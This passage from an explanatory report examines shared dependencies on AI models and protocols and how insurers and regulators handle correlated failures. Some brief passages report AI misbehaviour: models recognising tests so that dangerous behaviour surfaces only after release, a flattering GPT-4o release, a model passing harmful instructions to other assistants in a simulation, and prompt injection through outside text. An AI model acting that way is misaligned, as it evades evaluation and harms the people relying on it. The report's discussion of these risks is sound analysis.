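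The second-choice model may also be worse. If its yearly risk of failure is 1.5% instead of 1%, the expected number of failures among the 100 deployers rises from 1 to 1.25. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the split increases expected damage. If damage equals the square of that number, the split still reduces it from 100 units to about 63, and would reduce it until the second model's risk reached about 2.9%. These figures count only major failures. A weaker model would also make more small mistakes every day, and the harm from those could easily outweigh the protection against a rare disaster.

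Diversity may also help over the longer term. Models that train repeatedly on their own output lose quality, which is known as model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that having more dissimilar models reduced this problem. The models in that study differed in their training data, but companies that buy from several providers may get models trained on much the same text.

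Choosing models from different brands could therefore reduce the risk less than expected. A regulator or industry group that wanted real diversity would need to test which models share errors, then check whether they also share infrastructure. Claude and Grok, for example, share a computing site.

### Several protocols

Using several protocols would limit the reach of a flaw like the one in MCP only if the others were designed differently. Some weaknesses come from what a protocol does. Any protocol that lets agents read outside text can expose them to prompt injection, and any that starts programs on a user's computer needs rules for which commands to allow.

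Using several protocols would also make it harder for AI applications and tools to work together. With one protocol, 10 applications and 1,000 tools need 1,010 pieces of connecting software, one each. With three protocols, they need 3,030 if each supports all three. If each supports only one, and the tools are split evenly among the protocols, each application can reach only a third of the tools.

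If deployments used a wider mix of protocols, developers would probably build translators to convert messages between them. A popular translator would become a new shared part, with the same risks as the LiteLLM gateway. Deployers that avoided translators by supporting every protocol themselves would have more code to secure, and an attacker would need to find a flaw in only one protocol.

Supporting a second protocol for everything is the least promising of the four proposals. A deployer worried about losing MCP could instead build direct connections to the few tools it can't do without. That would cost less, though the connections would need their own testing.

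### One protocol with several implementations

Separate implementations of one protocol keep tools compatible while protecting against ordinary coding mistakes. *Dissimilar Redundancy in DeFi* (2022) concludes that having several clients had been very beneficial to Ethereum over more than six years, despite the high cost of maintaining them.

Engineers can also find bugs by sending the same inputs to every implementation and comparing the results. One such tool found most of the known bugs that could make Ethereum clients disagree, plus two new ones. Even users who run only one implementation benefit, because they get the fixed version.

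Ethereum clients must calculate the same results, or the network can split. *Unveiling Ethereum's P2P Network* (2025) also describes compatibility problems between clients. MCP requires much less agreement. If two implementations interpret a message differently, an application may lose access to a tool, but thousands of other deployers don't have to accept the same result.

The number of implementations matters less than how many people use each one. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) describes how a bug in a majority client could make most validators cast inconsistent votes, which the network would penalize by confiscating some of their deposits. Similarly, if 90% of deployers used one MCP development kit, having three others available would protect very few of them.

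Anthropic's four development kits for MCP all had the same weakness because they shared one design. An independent team might have avoided it by making its kit run only approved commands by default, as OX Security proposed, but only if the team considered the behaviour a fault, which Anthropic did not. If a protocol's rules require the unsafe behaviour, every correct implementation will have it.

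Several implementations of a protocol are worth funding when thousands of organisations depend on it, as long as different teams maintain them and each has a substantial share of users. The protocol's design still needs its own security review.

### The case for one well-maintained system

The best argument for standardising is that a mix spreads money and expertise more thinly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that using different models takes extra resources, and that a standard model is easier to maintain and more predictable. A deployer with two models has to test both, and retest whenever either changes. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous behaviour may not appear until after release.

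Using more models could spread security reviewers more thinly, which could cancel the benefit of diversity. Suppose ten reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of spotting a given flaw. If all ten examine one model, they miss the flaw 11% of the time. If five examine each of two models, each group misses a given flaw in its model 33% of the time, about three times as often.

Suppose the 100 deployers are split evenly between two models, and halving the review each model gets triples its yearly risk of failure from 1% to 3%. If the models fail independently, the chance that all 100 deployments fail in the same year is 0.09%, compared with 1% for a single well-reviewed model. But the expected number of failures rises from one a year to three. The two models would do more harm on average even if damage equals the square of the number of failures, because expected damage would rise from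 100 units a year to about 155.

This example assumes a fixed supply of reviewers. Competing companies hire their own, so a second model may add reviewers instead of only dividing the existing ones. The argument for standardising is stronger for free software, where a few volunteers may maintain a project that thousands of companies use.

The case for sharing a large provider's model is also strong for defences that only a very large company can afford. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models to find their weaknesses, with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a finished base model. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduced failures sixfold on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using similar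 automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in the company's web-browsing agent. Every customer of a large provider gets the resulting defences, and a small provider could not match the spending behind them.

However, OpenAI chose the test, and some attacks still work after a sixfold improvement. Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, was the one that passed harmful instructions to most of the assistants in the simulation of shared documents. A better-defended model is less likely to fail, but a successful attack can still affect everyone who uses that model.

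Providers can reduce this remaining risk without a second model by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, and by letting customers return to the previous version, which they have already tested. Neither measure helps when the old version has the same flaw or the whole service goes down, so hospitals, banks and other essential services still have good reason to keep a second provider.

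## How are insurers and regulators dealing with shared AI dependencies?

A single insurer may cover hundreds of deployers that use the same model. If that model fails, they could all file claims at once. Insurers call this kind of exposure accumulation risk.

### One large claim or a thousand small ones

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers for $1 million each, and every deployer has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $21 million is enough to cover a year's claims in at least 999 years out of 1,000.

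Now suppose a tenth of each deployer's risk comes from one shared model. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but in about one year in 1,000 every customer claims and the insurer owes $1 billion. If it collects $15 million a year in premiums, it would take about 67 years to collect that $1 billion.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price a model provider's mistake that causes losses at many.

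Insurers usually manage catastrophe risk by spreading their business across regions, since a hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan. This works less well for AI. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

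Losses can accumulate in several ways, and an insurer has to look for each differently. For a single point of failure, such as a model provider, the insurer can add up the cover it has sold to that provider's customers. That total would miss losses from a shared external trigger, such as a hidden instruction that works on several companies' models, because the trigger can hit customers with no supplier in common. When agents pass failures to each other, the total loss depends on which agents are connected, so an insurer would need a map of those connections. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges risk modellers to develop catastrophe scenarios that include both single points of failure and interactions between agents.

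### What do insurers cover, cap and exclude?

Many insurance policies don't mention AI. If a company's AI agent deletes a client's records, the company's cyber or professional liability policy might pay, even though the insurer never charged for that risk. This is known as silent coverage, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under it.

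Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the Lloyd's of London insurance market told its members to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. Some insurers now sell cover for particular AI faults. Munich Re has insured since 2018 against models that lose accuracy as conditions change, and Armilla covers AI "hallucinations", or invented answers. Other insurers are removing cover. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has published clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The study relied mostly on public descriptions of products, so it may overstate what insurers would pay.

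Excluding all generative AI is a blunt response to accumulation risk. It removes cover for one chatbot's bad advice, which an insurer could easily afford, along with cover for a mass failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a narrower exclusion for losses that insurers cannot yet handle, such as those from a failure at a model provider. Insurers could then cover a deployer's own mistakes, but the deployer would have no protection against the failures most likely to hit everyone together. (Several of the paper's authors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have an interest in a larger market.)

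Insurers can also use an aggregation clause to cap what they pay for related losses. Suppose an accounting firm's AI gives 400 clients the same wrong tax advice, costing each $50,000, and the firm's policy pays up to $5 million per event. If the faulty model counts as one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If each piece of advice counts as a separate event, the insurer could owe the full $20 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that policies should specify what makes losses count as one event.

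A clause that limits an insurer's payout to each customer doesn't limit its total payout to 1,000 customers with the same provider. To limit the total, the insurer has to restrict how much cover it sells to users of one model, or pass some of the risk to a reinsurer.

In August 2026, insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report cited in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

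The largest losses may be too big for private insurers to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes catastrophe bonds, an insurance fund owned by AI developers and government support. It warns that an AI catastrophe causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but insurers did withdraw terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, and the lack of cover delayed construction projects.

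### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. It distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on one supplier, from correlation, where separate systems make similar mistakes because they share data, design or decision rules. Cueto reports that correlation may show up only as a pattern of complaints, claims or lawsuits at different companies.

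The report sorts AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread.

| Zone | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited losses with a clear cause | One shop's chatbot promises the wrong refund |
| A clear cause that affects many companies | A model provider has an outage |
| Errors that are hard to explain, with unclear liability | Several agents contribute to a bad loan decision |
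| Systemic losses whose causes and size nobody can determine in advance | Agents across an industry disrupt each other |

The examples are illustrative and do not come from the report. Existing insurance can in principle cover the limited losses. A risk can move to a different zone as companies adopt more AI or improve their controls. Rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions may be early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

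Researchers from St. Gallen interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them executives at the insurer Zurich. The study did not measure how often shared failures occur or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) describes the zones as purely conceptual. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what executives at one large insurer worry about, but the comparisons of models' errors are much better evidence that correlation exists.

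### What have financial authorities done?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned in April 2025 that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making price swings worse. It also identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing as a possible systemic risk. In November 2026, European Central Bank research found that AI could expose financial firms to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

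Britain has a law that could bring AI suppliers under direct supervision. The Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators published their rules for such companies in November 2024. But in July 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap* reported only that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated.

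The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has a similar system. European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 companies included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, the authorities therefore supervise Amazon's cloud business as a critical supplier, but not Anthropic, which controls how the model changes.

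Existing rules also fit outages better than wrong answers. British financial firms must decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, usually as a length of time. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes a lending model that becomes less accurate as a bank attracts a new kind of customer. The model still answers every application on time, so the bank records no disruption. The paper proposes deciding in advance how inaccurate a model can become before the service counts as having failed. Such a limit could also catch a bad model update if the bank measures the right kind of error.

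Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so authorities should go further and limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their proof assumes that a review cannot stop an irreversible action. This may be true of an agent that trades in milliseconds, but a bank can hold a large payment until somebody checks it, so their argument is strongest for actions that no one can delay.

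### Does the EU AI Act cover shared dependence?

The EU AI Act covers the risk of correlated failure only in part. Under its definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society.

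The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models, and it counts having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as evidence of wide reach. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties could make a widely shared model less likely to fail. But they apply to one model at a time, and nobody has to work out how many hospitals or banks would stop working without it. The Act also doesn't require deployers to have a backup. A modest model built into most payroll software might fall outside the category despite its reach, and the duties don't cover shared parts such as MCP, which are not models.

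### Which practical measures would help?

| Measure | Shared failure it addresses | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of dependencies | Hidden reliance on one supplier | EU financial firms |
| Tested fallback | Loss of a supplier or model | EU financial firms must test continuity plans, but need not have a second model |
| Staged updates | A faulty release | Neither DORA nor the AI Act requires them |
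| Incident reporting | The same fault at firms that don't know of each other | EU financial firms and developers of the most advanced models |
| Stress test across firms | Firms that react alike or need the same backup | No general requirement for AI failures |

DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. European authorities used these registers to choose the 19 critical suppliers, which is good evidence that registers can reveal concentration. Registers are less useful for detecting correlated failures, because two models from unrelated companies can make the same mistake. Zurich recommends mapping dependencies beyond direct suppliers, which might reveal that two rival models run at the same computing site.

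The most direct evidence is for tested fallbacks. When Anthropic's own service failed in June 2026, customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google could keep working. But a fallback that works for one firm may not work for all of them at once. Suppose a provider with 60% of the market fails, and its customers turn to a rival that has 25% of the market and a fifth of its capacity unused. The rival can take on about 6% of the market, or roughly one in ten of the customers who need it.

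A stress test across firms could reveal this shortage in advance. The closest precedent is a Bank of England exercise, completed in 2024, in which about 50 financial firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that were unwilling to lend them more. Each fund's plan looked sensible on its own, and the problem appeared only when the Bank compared the answers. An AI version could involve asking each firm which model it would switch to, then asking that model's provider how many firms it could serve.

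Staged updates limit the harm from a bad release. CrowdStrike, by contrast, sent its faulty file to everyone at once. Staging works best when a fault is obvious. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group and released it anyway, so a small trial helps only if somebody checks for the right problem. Developers also have to shorten the stages when attackers already know about the flaw an update fixes.

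Incident reports can reveal links between failures that the affected firms think are unrelated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's for aviation. It cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safety advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. That is encouraging, but medical procedures stay in use for years, whereas AI models change quickly. AI reports would need to name the exact model version, or investigators could not tell whether two incidents had a common cause.

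### Cost, secrecy and the advantage of size

Each of these measures costs money, and deployers may spend too little on them because other firms get part of the benefit. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion about preventing cyberattacks that can spread between firms, and use it to argue for regulation. But a small company that uses AI to draft newsletters gains little from a second provider, so it makes more sense to impose the expensive duties only on services people cannot do without, as financial regulators already do.

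Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, because a national register of which banks depend on which models would be valuable to an attacker, and providers may not want rivals to know who supplies their computing power. Regulators could keep the full register secret and publish only totals. The totals would still show a bank how many others used its chosen backup, but not whether the backup shared a building with its main supplier. Banks would have to rely on the regulator to warn them privately about that.

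The rules could also strengthen the large suppliers they are meant to control. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a provider that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Customers might also treat official supervision as a mark of quality, although Britain's rules forbid critical third parties from implying that regulators endorse them. Designation applies only to suppliers whose failure would matter to the whole system, so the smallest providers escape most of the cost, but they may still lose business if banks demand the same tests and paperwork from every supplier.
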